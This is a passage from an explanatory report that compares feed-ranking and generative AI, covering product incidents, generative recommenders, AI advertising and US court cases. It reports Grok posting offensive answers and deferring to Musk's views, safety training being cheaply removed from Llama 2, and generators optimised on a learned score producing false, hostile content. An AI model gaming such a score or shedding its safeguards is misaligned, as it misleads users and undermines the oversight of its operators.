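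New faults also appeared as xAI fixed old ones. Willison (2025) records two in the next model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the scandal and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion on an issue, it searched for Musk's. xAI added a line to the prompt to prevent each fault, and then had to extend one of the lines. In March 2026 X was again investigating racist posts by Grok, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), an AI-written summary of news reports.

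### Switching a system off

A platform can turn off its ranking model and list posts by date, and people will still have a usable feed. A chatbot can't answer anything without its model, but its operator can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o began flattering users, or pause replies, as xAI did with Grok. Both kinds of system usually run on the company's own computers, so the company can stop them for every user within hours.

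Companies hesitate to stop a system mostly because people like it. The Indian platform that tried a random feed lost much of its usage. Belli notes that in 2025 OpenAI temporarily brought back a retired model after some users felt betrayed by the tone of its less flattering successor. Stopping a system also doesn't undo its earlier effects. People who turned off X's algorithm still followed the accounts it had shown them, and screenshots of Grok's posts remained after the posts were gone.

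A company can't stop a generative model once it has published the model's parameters. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's filters, logs or system prompt, and can copy it for others. If the company releases a safer version, it can't make people switch to it. Meta offered LLaMA only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the parameters on 4chan.

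In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 contained images of child sexual abuse, and recommended that websites stop distributing versions of the model without safeguards. Runway, which had released the model, removed it from Hugging Face in 2024, but other people's copies stayed online.

Safety training doesn't solve the problem, because whoever has the parameters can train the model further. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

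X's publication of its ranking weights in August 2026 was different from the release of an image generator's weights, although both are called "weights". X disclosed the numbers it used and could change them the next day. Somebody who copied the whole ranking system would have little to rank without X's posts, users and their histories, whereas a copied image generator needs only a computer and a request to produce images.

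Publishing a generative model's parameters does make it easier to inspect. Researchers can test the model as often as they like, examine its internal workings and be sure that nobody has quietly updated it. The generative models that outsiders can inspect most thoroughly are therefore also the ones that no company can withdraw.

### What users can change

YouTube gives viewers several buttons for rejecting recommendations. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, published in September 2022, used data from 22,722 volunteers to measure their effect. Mozilla treated a recommendation as unwanted if it resembled a video that the person had already rejected. Engadget reported the results:

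| Button | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Someone who would otherwise have seen 100 unwanted videos would still see 89 after using "not interested". According to 9to5Google, YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable aim for political news, but it does little to help someone recovering from an eating disorder who keeps seeing diet videos. YouTube may have improved the buttons since.

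A chronological feed gives users stronger control, and European law requires very large platforms to offer a feed without profiling. But the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram suggests that a chronological feed may also be duller and contain more untrustworthy content.

Chatbot users can ask for what they want, but the model may not comply, and other settings may be unavailable. Wang and colleagues could not switch off web search in Gemini, so they asked it in each prompt not to search. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports that ChatGPT saves information about a user when it seems useful for later conversations, so the user doesn't choose each entry. Nobody seems to have tested chatbot settings on the scale of Mozilla's study, so there is little basis for assuming that they work better than YouTube's buttons.

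Curational AI's clearest advantage over generative AI is that it is easier to correct, because its operator can calculate how a new weight will change the ranking of a given set of posts. It is also somewhat easier to inspect. It gives platforms an opportunity to prevent harm, but they mostly choose not to take it. A feed is no easier to stop than a chatbot as long as both run on the company's computers. Once people have downloaded a model, the company cannot stop their copies, even if the model has never done anything its user didn't ask for.

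## What happens when one system both selects and generates?

Many products now combine curational and generative AI. A single screen may show a post that a person wrote, a summary that one model generated and an advertisement that another model selected. Four kinds of mixed system are common enough to compare.

| Mixed system | What it generates | Who wrote what people see | Main change in control |
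|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ranked by a language model | Judgements about posts, which viewers don't see | The people who posted | The operator can rank by meaning as well as by past clicks |
| Generative recommender | A new or edited item | Partly the model, sometimes with an uploader or the viewer | The operator no longer depends on what people have posted |
| AI search answer | A summary of web pages | The model, using other people's facts | The operator chooses the sources and composes the answer |
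| Chatbot with advertising | The answer beside the advertisement | The advertiser and the model, separately or together | Advertisers may gain influence over a conversation |

### Feeds that a language model reads

X ranks its feed with a model adapted from Grok. Instagram also uses a language model to analyse posts. PetaPixel's *Meta Says It Has Scanned Every Single Public Instagram Post* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July that a language model had scanned every public post for its topic and tone. A traditional recommender infers what a new video is about mainly from who watches it, so it has little information at first. A language model can recognise a sarcastic review of a bicycle pump before anyone has seen it. Zuckerberg said that more personalized recommendations had raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%.

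People still write the posts in such a feed, but the operator can now describe in ordinary words what to promote, as Piccardi's team did when it had a language model look for posts that showed contempt for democracy. Users can sometimes do the same. In February 2026, Threads, another Meta network, introduced a feature that lets people ask for more or less of a subject for three days by writing a post that begins "Dear Algo".

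The disadvantage is that words are less exact than weights. If a model mistakes sarcasm for abuse, it may rank the post lower without the author or the operator noticing.

### Recommenders that make the item

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Recommendation*, proposed a system that could make an item when the existing ones didn't satisfy a viewer. It works as follows:

1. An "instructor" model reads what the viewer has asked for, along with records such as clicks and viewing time. It starts the generator if the viewer requests something new or has repeatedly rejected items made by people.
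2. An "AI editor" alters an existing item, for instance by shortening a video or changing its style, or an "AI creator" makes a new one. Both can also use facts from the web.
3. The software checks the result for bias, privacy, safety, accuracy and legality, and adds a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated.
4. The item goes straight to the viewer or joins the catalogue, where it competes with items made by people.
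5. The viewer's reaction becomes evidence for the next round.

The clicks matter because people can't always describe what they like. In one of the paper's examples, a viewer's history shows that they enjoy Jay Chou's songs, and the viewer names a different singer. The system then makes a video of that singer performing one of Chou's songs.

Wang and colleagues tested small parts of this design on a dataset of 4,570 short videos and 7,895 users. In one test, software either picked a frame from a video as its thumbnail or generated a thumbnail to suit the user. The generated thumbnails were more similar to those of videos the user had liked, scoring 0.537 for similarity, compared with 0.514 for chosen frames and 0.498 for the originals. These scores came from models, so they don't show that people would have clicked more.

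One generated thumbnail showed a man in a white shirt and red tie because of the user's viewing history. The uploader hadn't filmed him in those clothes, and the user hadn't asked for them. Misleading thumbnails are not new, but the uploader might be blamed for this one without ever having seen it.

The researchers also suggested deleting generated items after viewing, so that nobody could reuse them in an inappropriate context. That would protect privacy, but it would leave an auditor or a worried parent with no record of what a viewer saw.

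Engineers also use the term "generative recommendation" for systems that only select existing content. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, reported in 2025 that its OneRec system was handling about a quarter of its recommendation requests. Such a system gives each video a short code, and similar videos share part of their codes. The model generates a code one piece at a time, much as a chatbot generates tokens, and the software looks up the matching video. If no video has that code, the lookup finds nothing, so the viewer doesn't get an invented video.

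Companies have been more cautious about deploying the kind that creates items. In September 2024, Meta said it was testing AI pictures in Facebook and Instagram feeds, some based on a user's interests and some including the user's face. A month later, Zuckerberg predicted much more AI-made content in the company's feeds (Hays, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg says a lot more AI generated content is coming*). He has also said that AI will "generate great personalized content" (TweakTown, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI generated content is the future of social media*). His statements describe a plan and don't establish that Meta runs all five steps at scale.

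### When an engagement score guides the making

An ordinary feed can only choose the highest-scoring post p for viewer v from a catalogue C:

choose p in C to maximize score(v, p)

A generator has parameters θ, which training can adjust so that the posts it makes get higher scores:

adjust θ to maximize the average of score(v, p) over the posts p that the generator makes

The score then influences what gets written as well as what ranks highest. In the invented three-post example, the insult scored 0.67 when a reply had a weight of 10. Suppose the platform has a model write three variations of that insult and shows the one with the highest predicted score. The numbers for these variations are also invented.

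| Version | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Probability of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original insult | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| Polite criticism | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| Insult that mentions the viewer's town | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.87 |
| False claim that the politician will close the viewer's library | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.006 | 1.20 |

The software picks the false claim. If the viewer replies angrily, the generator can learn to make more claims like it. Nobody asked for a false claim and no person wrote this one, whereas a person did write the insult in the ordinary feed.

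A learned score is also only an estimate of what the operator wants, and a generator trained to raise it can end up producing outputs that score well only because the estimate is wrong. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) trained language models to raise such a score and used a larger model as a stand-in for the true standard. Beyond a certain point, further training made the answers worse by that standard.

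Advertising provides the best evidence that companies already use part of this loop. In 2025 Daniel Jiang and colleagues at Meta described AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of advertisers' text on Facebook. They trained a scoring model on the performance of past advertisements, then trained AdLlama to write text that scored highly. In a ten-week experiment with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those given AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those given a model trained to imitate good advertisements.

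The advertisers still supplied the original text and decided which suggestions to run. AdLlama learned from a batch of past results, not from each viewer's latest click. But Meta is extending the approach. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that nine million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI creative tools, and that new tools help advertisers "translate performance data into their creative decisions".

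People can also be part of the loop. The owner of a Facebook page who sees that one picture has done well can ask a generator for twenty more like it. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein (2024) studied 120 Facebook pages, many run by spammers or scammers, that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One image had 40 million views, and Facebook sometimes showed such images to people who didn't follow the pages.

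| Part of the loop | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Engagement predictions order the posts | Standard practice |
| People generate posts to attract engagement | Observed on Facebook |
| A company trains a generator on past clicks | Observed in Facebook advertising |
| A platform makes posts for a viewer who hasn't asked for them | Meta has tested it, but has not shown that clicks train the generator |
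| A fully automatic loop makes posts more hostile or changes what viewers want | Conjecture |

Carroll's simulations of preference change make the last possibility more credible, but they modelled recommenders choosing from existing content. A generator would have more ways to influence people, and perhaps more ways to satisfy them without making them angry. The result would depend heavily on what the operator's score rewarded.

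### Feeds made only of AI content

Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, inside its Meta AI app in September 2025. Users can make a video from scratch or remix one from the feed (Kumari, 2026, *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*). They can also post it to Instagram or Facebook, so the videos aren't confined to an AI-only feed. Meta also planned to test a subscription for people who wanted to make more videos.

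Meta tested a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico after what it called "strong early traction". The company had reported that content made in the Meta AI app tripled in a year, but Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App* points out that Vibes hadn't existed a year earlier. Meta gave no usage figures for the feed itself.

Vibes still seemed to be running in August 2026, when Meta launched Pocket across the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*). Pocket is a feed of small AI-generated games that people make by typing a description. Creative Bloq's *Forget Instagram, Meta's new social media app swaps photos and reels* lists both Pocket and Vibes, the AI video app, among Meta's experimental apps.

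OpenAI opened its rival app, Sora, on 30 September 2025. Its best-known feature let people scan their faces and put themselves in generated videos. Monthly downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to 1.1 million by February, according to figures in iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. Downloads count new installations, so they don't show how many people kept using the app. OpenAI announced the closure in March, and Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

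OpenAI gave no official reason for closing Sora at the time. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes the closure to how much computing power Sora used. There had also been complaints about deepfakes, and Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) notes that OpenAI restricted videos of figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after protests from families and an actors' union. A later headline, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, suggests that the closure may not be permanent.

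These feeds looked like the generative recommender that Wang's team had proposed, but people wrote the prompts. A Sora user who requested a fake video of King decided what it showed, and OpenAI's ranking then helped determine how many others saw it. OpenAI also owned the generator, so it could have refused to make the video.

### Search answers with borrowed facts

An AI search tool usually turns the user's question into one or more searches, selects some of the pages it finds and gives passages from them to a language model, which writes an answer with links. An error can therefore start in the selection or in the writing.

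In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, advised a user to add glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. The advice came from an old joke on Reddit. The system selected a bad source, then generated a summary that left out the context that made the joke obvious. An ordinary list of results would at least have shown the user that the advice came from a stranger on a forum.

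Links help only if they support the text and people follow them. In a 2023 test of four early AI search engines, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found that the cited pages fully supported only about half of the engines' sentences. Newer systems may be much better, but 31% of answers in the European broadcasters' 2025 test still had serious problems with their sources.

The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one, so few people seem to check the sources. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of that gap may exist because Google shows summaries for questions that need only a short answer.

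A publisher can therefore supply the facts for an answer without controlling its wording or having the reader visit its site. But it can try to influence which sources the system selects. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) found that changes such as adding quotations and statistics could raise a web page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. Some of those changes make a page more informative, but dishonest publishers can use them too.

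### Advertisements beside the answer or inside it

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT wrote. In this design, a curational system chooses an advertisement to suit the conversation, and a generative system writes the answer. The advertiser remains the author of the advertisement, and a reader can tell it apart from the answer.

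Since December 2025, Meta has used what people tell its AI assistant to personalize posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, except in some places such as the European Union and the United Kingdom. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking may then see advertisements for boots in a feed that contains no generated text.

It is harder to know who is speaking when the advertisement is part of the answer. Brian Tang and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked products into its replies and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to notice the advertising and rated replies higher when the advertisements were unlabelled. Once they learned about the advertisements, they found them manipulative and intrusive.

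Paul Dütting and colleagues (2024) have described how several advertisers could even share a sentence. Each advertiser has its own language model and bids for influence over each token. In one version, the software averages the models' probabilities according to the bids:

probability of a token = Σ bᵢpᵢ ÷ Σ bᵢ

where bᵢ is advertiser i's bid and pᵢ is the probability that its model gives the token. Suppose a hotel bids 3 and an airline bids 1 for the next word of a travel advertisement. The hotel's model gives "rooms" a probability of 0.8, and the airline's gives it 0.1. The combined probability is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.625. The researchers had advertising text in mind, not ordinary chatbot answers. If a company used the method for answers, neither the hotel nor the airline would have written the recommendation, but both would have paid to shape it.

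### How platforms label, pay for and limit AI-made posts

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* examined 40 platforms between April and June 2025. Twenty-seven of them had published explicit rules on AI-made posts, usually by extending their existing rules.

| What the platform does | Number of platforms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applies existing bans to AI-made posts | 25 | SoundCloud forbids using AI to impersonate someone |
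| Asks for disclosure or adds labels | 18 | YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic scenes |
| Controls what comes out of its own AI tools | 14 | TikTok runs a safety check before a user posts the result |
| Offers users information or controls | 17 | Pixiv lets people hide AI-made work |
| Limits how people earn money from it | 6 | Medium keeps AI-written stories out of its paid programme |
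| Sets special limits on posting or sharing it | 5 | Stack Overflow bans AI-written answers |

OnlyFans and Pixabay require a label on everything made with AI, while six large platforms, including Facebook and TikTok, mostly require one only if the result looks real. The narrower rule seems sensible for a general network, because a label on every retouched photograph would soon mean very little. It suits an art site less well, because buyers may care who made an image even when it is obviously unreal.

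Platforms also limit generated content by changing how they select it. Medium allows people to post stories written entirely by AI but excludes them from wider recommendation. Software that detects AI writing is unreliable, and demoting a human writer's story by mistake does less damage than deleting it, though the writer may never find out it was demoted. Of the 13 platforms that automatically label posts as AI-made, the study found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal a wrong label.

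Many of the same companies encourage people to generate posts. The study found AI tools for users on 17 of the 40 platforms. Pinterest's terms for its business tools make the user "solely responsible" for judging whether the output is accurate and suitable to publish.

These are the platforms' stated rules, which they may not fully enforce. Some have changed since the study. In November 2025, for example, TikTok announced a setting that lets users see fewer AI-generated videos.

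### Is prompting like being served by a recommender?

Lev Manovich would see these products as more alike than their engineering suggests. In *From Recommendations to Generation*, he writes that he almost never searches YouTube and instead refreshes its home page, probably hundreds of times a day, to see what it offers (Manovich, 2024). He describes this habit and his use of image generators as part of a move from a "deterministic culture", in which people have full control but must make endless choices, to a "probabilistic culture", in which they indicate what they like and software makes the remaining choices.

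Manovich draws an analogy between recommenders and generators. A user tells either kind of system what they like, directly or through their behaviour, and the system responds with something from a range of possibilities too large for anyone to explore. A generator also draws on the huge archive of human work on the web, so Manovich considers it a new way of using that archive. He accepts that the analogy "does not apply in every respect", and notes that a recommender usually recommends songs based on other songs, whereas people mostly direct a generator with words.

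This is persuasive as an account of what using these tools feels like, but a prompt seems closer to a search than to a recommendation. Manovich says that search gives people more control because they declare what they want, even if they can't predict the results. Someone who types a description into an image generator also declares what they want. His comparison fits a generative recommender better, since that system can work from clicks without a request.

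The comparison also leaves out cases where the catalogue has nothing suitable. Suppose a woman looks for a photograph of her grandparents' wedding, which nobody photographed. A search engine or a feed can offer her only pictures of other weddings, and she can see that they show other people. An image generator can give her a convincing picture of her grandparents at the altar. She may be glad of it, but if her children later find it without a label, they could easily mistake it for a real photograph.

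## How does United States law treat selection and generation?

American law on online harm depends heavily on who made the content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids courts to treat an online service "as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

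Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to a 1995 ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. A New York court had held that Prodigy could be liable for an anonymous libel on one of its message boards because it moderated them. A company that never removed anything would have been safer from liability. Section 230 let companies moderate without becoming responsible for everything their moderators missed.

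To use this defence, a company generally has to show that it runs an online service, that the lawsuit treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that somebody else provided the information. X can usually meet the last condition by pointing to the user who wrote a post, but OpenAI can't easily name another author for a sentence that ChatGPT composed.

Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this difference in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*. Brookings' *The Supreme Court and Social Media Platform Liability* explains that relatives of Nohemi Gonzalez, whom ISIS terrorists killed in Paris in 2015, sued Google, arguing that YouTube had recommended ISIS videos. Gorsuch observed that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and he assumed for the sake of argument that Section 230 does not protect such output.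 His remark at the hearing is not binding on courts, but Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, has also said that it shouldn't cover tools like ChatGPT.

The wording matters most when a system mixes selection with writing. Suppose a false claim about a dentist reaches readers in four different ways:

| What the system does | Who provided the false claim | Likely result under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
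| A feed promotes a user's post that calls the dentist a fraud | The user | Protected in most of the country |
| An AI search answer quotes the post word for word | The user | Probably protected, like an ordinary search result |
| An AI search answer turns "I felt cheated" into "convicted of fraud" | Mostly the model | Probably not protected |
| A chatbot invents the conviction | The model | Probably not protected |

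The rows on AI answers are predictions from the statute's wording, not settled law. A company that Section 230 doesn't protect can still win in court. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for libel, and a Georgia judge ruled against him in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown that the company was at fault or that he had lost anything. The dentist would have a stronger case if patients believed the chatbot and went elsewhere.

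Section 230 doesn't distinguish harm that a user directs from harm caused by system behaviour nobody requested. A Grok user who asked for a picture of a woman without her clothes directed the harm, but xAI was probably responsible for the picture at least "in part" because Grok made it. A user who posts hateful material also directs the harm, yet the platform that recommends it to thousands of people usually keeps its Section 230 protection. Congress addressed sexual images separately in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

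### Is a recommendation the platform's own speech?

Courts broadly agree that Section 230 protects a platform that only hosts a user's post, but they disagree about whether it also protects a platform that selects the post and shows it to someone who didn't ask for it.

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives argued that Facebook had directed Hamas material to people likely to sympathise with it. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Facebook. It held that arranging and distributing other people's posts is part of a publisher's ordinary work, even when an algorithm does it. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed in part. He argued that when Facebook suggests a friend or group, it sends its own message that the user will like that person or group.

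The Supreme Court could have settled the matter in *Gonzalez* but declined to address it, according to AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*. The Fourth Circuit then followed the older view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a suit by the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 shooting at a Black church in Charleston. She alleged that Facebook's recommendations had radicalized the gunman. The judges accepted that Facebook directs harmful content to receptive users for profit but said that only Congress could change the law, according to the legal news site Mondaq. In October 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear her appeal, one of two Section 230 cases it turned away at the start of that term, according to Lancaster (2025), *Supreme Court Declines To Address Section 230 in Two Cases*.

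The Third Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in August 2024, in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after TikTok's feed showed her a "Blackout Challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the previous month about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan had written in *Moody* that choosing and organizing other people's speech produces "a distinctive expressive product". The Third Circuit's reasoning ran as follows:

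1. Under *Moody*, a platform's selection of posts is its own expression.
2. Section 230 protects a company only from claims about information that somebody else provided.
3. TikTok's recommendation of the video to Nylah was TikTok's own expression.
4. Section 230 therefore does not protect the recommendation.

The judges noted that the answer might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video. The argument fits how a feed works, since users don't ask for most of what it shows them. It is weakest where it moves from the first step to the third. An anthology expresses its editor's taste, but the poems in it still come from the poets, and the alleged danger to Nylah came from what the video showed. Her mother can best answer that she was suing over the decision to show the video to a ten-year-old, which TikTok alone made.

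In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and most of the big platforms, declined to follow *Anderson* in *Doe 1 v. Meta*, a case about Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Mondaq reports that the court treated recommendation as a form of publishing and held that the claims depended on what other people had posted. But two of the judges wrote that *Anderson* was right, and one urged the full court to reconsider its precedents. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

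The outcome of a case can therefore depend on where the victim sues. A federal judge in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit, applied *Anderson* when Mike Huckabee, the American ambassador to Israel, sued Meta over advertisements that falsely used his name to sell cannabis products. The judge held that Meta's decisions about which posts and advertisements to put at the top of people's feeds were its own speech.

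*Anderson* doesn't guarantee that victims will win even there. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), which arose from a racist massacre at a supermarket in Buffalo, a New York appeals court described the law as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" for the companies. On this view, Section 230 protects recommendations if they count as other people's information, and the First Amendment protects them if they are the company's own speech. The First Amendment defense is less certain than the Section 230 defense, because the First Amendment allows liability for some harmful speech and courts have begun to doubt that a personalized feed is speech at all.

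### The feed as a mirror

*Moody* did not resolve that doubt. In a footnote, Kagan set aside feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined her opinion, asked separately whether it would matter if an algorithm automatically showed people whatever it predicted they would like. She also asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to decide which posts those are.

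A dispute over California's SB 976, a 2024 law, raised her first question. The law bars platforms from giving users they know are minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. It defines such a feed as one that selects or prioritizes users' posts using information about the viewer. It exempts search results and posts from creators the user has expressly asked to see. Even with consent, the default limit is one hour a day, and from January 2027 platforms must also check whether their users are minors.

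The trade group NetChoice first challenged the law on behalf of the whole industry. Judge Ryan Nelson's Ninth Circuit opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) rejected most of that challenge because some feeds convey a platform's message while others mostly show users their own revealed preferences, so a court has to look at each feed. Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, then sued separately with evidence about their own feeds.

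On 5 August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused to block the law while those cases continue. In his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), he summarised the message the companies claim to convey as roughly "we think you will find this interesting". He replied that the companies leave the decision about what is interesting to predictive models, and he called the resulting feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He considered a ban on nudity different because it reflects a value judgement by people at the company, whereas nobody at TikTok shows cat videos out of a belief that cats are good.

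Davila understood the technology fairly well, because Meta's expert had described a combined score much like X's. But a mirror is a poor comparison for such a score because, as with the invented insult, the operator can reorder a feed by changing one weight while the viewer's interests stay the same.

His conclusion could stand without the comparison to a mirror, because he also held that human involvement doesn't by itself turn a feed into expression. A shopkeeper can deliberately put sweets beside the till without expressing an opinion about sweets, and a company that gives replies more weight may likewise only want more replies.

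Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the whole approach is wrong. In Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, he argues that a judgement about what readers will enjoy is an opinion, and that publishers of tabloids and pulp fiction have always chosen material on that basis. Nothing in the First Amendment limits its protection to moral judgements. He also disputes Davila's separation of moderation from ranking. Meta and YouTube leave some disfavoured posts up but make them less likely to reach people, which applies a value judgement through the ranking system.

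He worries most about what governments could do with the ruling. If recommendations aren't speech, a president could dictate what platforms recommend, and a later law could cover search results too, even though SB 976 exempts them. A platform would have stronger protection for deleting a post than for promoting it, which he calls backwards. The think tank AEI adds that minors have their own free-speech rights, including a right to receive lawful material.

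The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supported California in the case, gives the main reply to Masnick. EPIC (2026) describes engagement features as a "content-agnostic" choice that made money to users' detriment. In a brief that Davila quoted, EPIC argued that the algorithms evaluate users without regard to what the posts mean. That distinguishes a feed from a tabloid, whose editor reads the story. It also answers part of Masnick's worry about presidents, because an order to promote friendly news would target content in a way that SB 976 does not. His worry about search is harder to answer, since most search engines also rank pages by prediction.

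EPIC's argument is weaker when a language model reads the posts, as one now does on Instagram. If a company uses the model's output to favour calm discussion, it is making a choice based on what the posts mean. Davila's reasoning also seems to give the strongest constitutional protection to the most deliberate interference. If X did multiply the scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000, that choice conveyed a preference more clearly than a ranking that favoured ragebait without anyone ordering it.

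Davila ruled on an early request with a limited record, and he could change his mind. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported that later in August he refused to suspend the law during the companies' appeal. The Ninth Circuit will probably hear the appeal in spring 2027.

### Lawsuits over design

Many plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over how an app works instead of what it shows. They object to infinite scroll, videos that play automatically and notifications at night, all of which would work the same way whatever users had posted. Companies reply that the distinction is artificial. After losing one such case, Meta argued that the plaintiff had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platform (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Each side has a point, since infinite scroll would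 not hold anyone's attention without content, but the same videos might hold a child for less time if they stopped after twenty minutes.

Nevada's highest court accepted the distinction in 2025 in a case against TikTok and applied it to Meta on 24 April 2026. It held that Section 230 shields platforms from claims about the content of posts but not from claims about "content-neutral design features", and that those features aren't expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect them. The highest court in Massachusetts also let a state suit against Meta go forward that April.

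Meta has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the Nevada decision. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Meta counts an 8–4 split among federal appeals courts and state courts over Section 230, with Nevada in the minority. Meta has an interest in showing a split, because the Court is more likely to hear a case when lower courts disagree. Meta also argues that the Nevada court can't be right both that Section 230 doesn't protect the choices at issue because they are Meta's own, and that the First Amendment doesn't protect those same choices.

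| Court and case | Does Section 230 protect the feature? | Is the feature the company's own expression? |
|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit, *Force* (2019) | Yes | Not decided |
| Third Circuit, *Anderson* (2024) | No | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit, *M.P.* (2025) | Yes | Not decided |
| New York appeals court, *Patterson* (2025) | Yes | If it is, the First Amendment protects it |
| Ninth Circuit, *Doe 1* (2026) | Yes | No, for the purposes of Section 230 |
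| Nevada Supreme Court (2025, 2026) | No | No |
| Federal judge in San Jose, *Meta v. Bonta* (2026) | Not decided | Not on the evidence so far |

The Nevada combination is consistent, because conduct can be a company's own and still express nothing, as with a shop owner's slippery floor. The companies can also consistently claim both protections, because Congress may give publishers more protection than the Constitution does. Courts disagree about whether autoplay and ranking are more like a slippery floor or a newspaper's front page. The answer may differ for the two features, because autoplay works the same way for every video, while a ranking system is meant to treat posts differently.

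Juries have begun to hear these cases. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent towards a young woman who said that addiction to their platforms had caused her depression and anxiety. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owes $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge upheld the award, and both companies have appealed. The verdict concerns one person, so it doesn't settle how social media affects teenagers in general, which researchers still dispute.

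Lawyers had picked the case as a test for over 3,300 similar ones in California's courts, so more verdicts were supposed to follow. But the companies have settled with most of the later test plaintiffs, and the others have dropped their claims. The most recent trial ended on 2 November, two days before opening statements, when Snap settled with two teenagers. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out that a settlement also keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view.

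The largest result so far also came from a settlement, which Meta reached with nearly every state in August 2026, a day after the head of Instagram testified. It is estimated to be worth $17 billion to $18 billion. According to International Business Times UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026), Meta must give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and let them choose a feed without an algorithm, which parents can make the default. Meta accepted these changes before any appeals court had decided whether a state could impose them.

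New Mexico stayed out of the agreement and has won two cases against Meta. In the first, a jury and a judge ordered Meta to pay more than $940 million for failing to protect young users from sexual exploitation, according to The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials over claims social media is hurting* (2026). The judge ordered $567 million of that and required Meta to add safeguards, such as blocking notifications at night (Swift, 2026, *US social media orders on Meta, Google, TikTok augur trouble*). In October, another judge imposed a $25 billion penalty after a jury found that Meta had misled the public about data privacy. Meta says it will appeal both cases.

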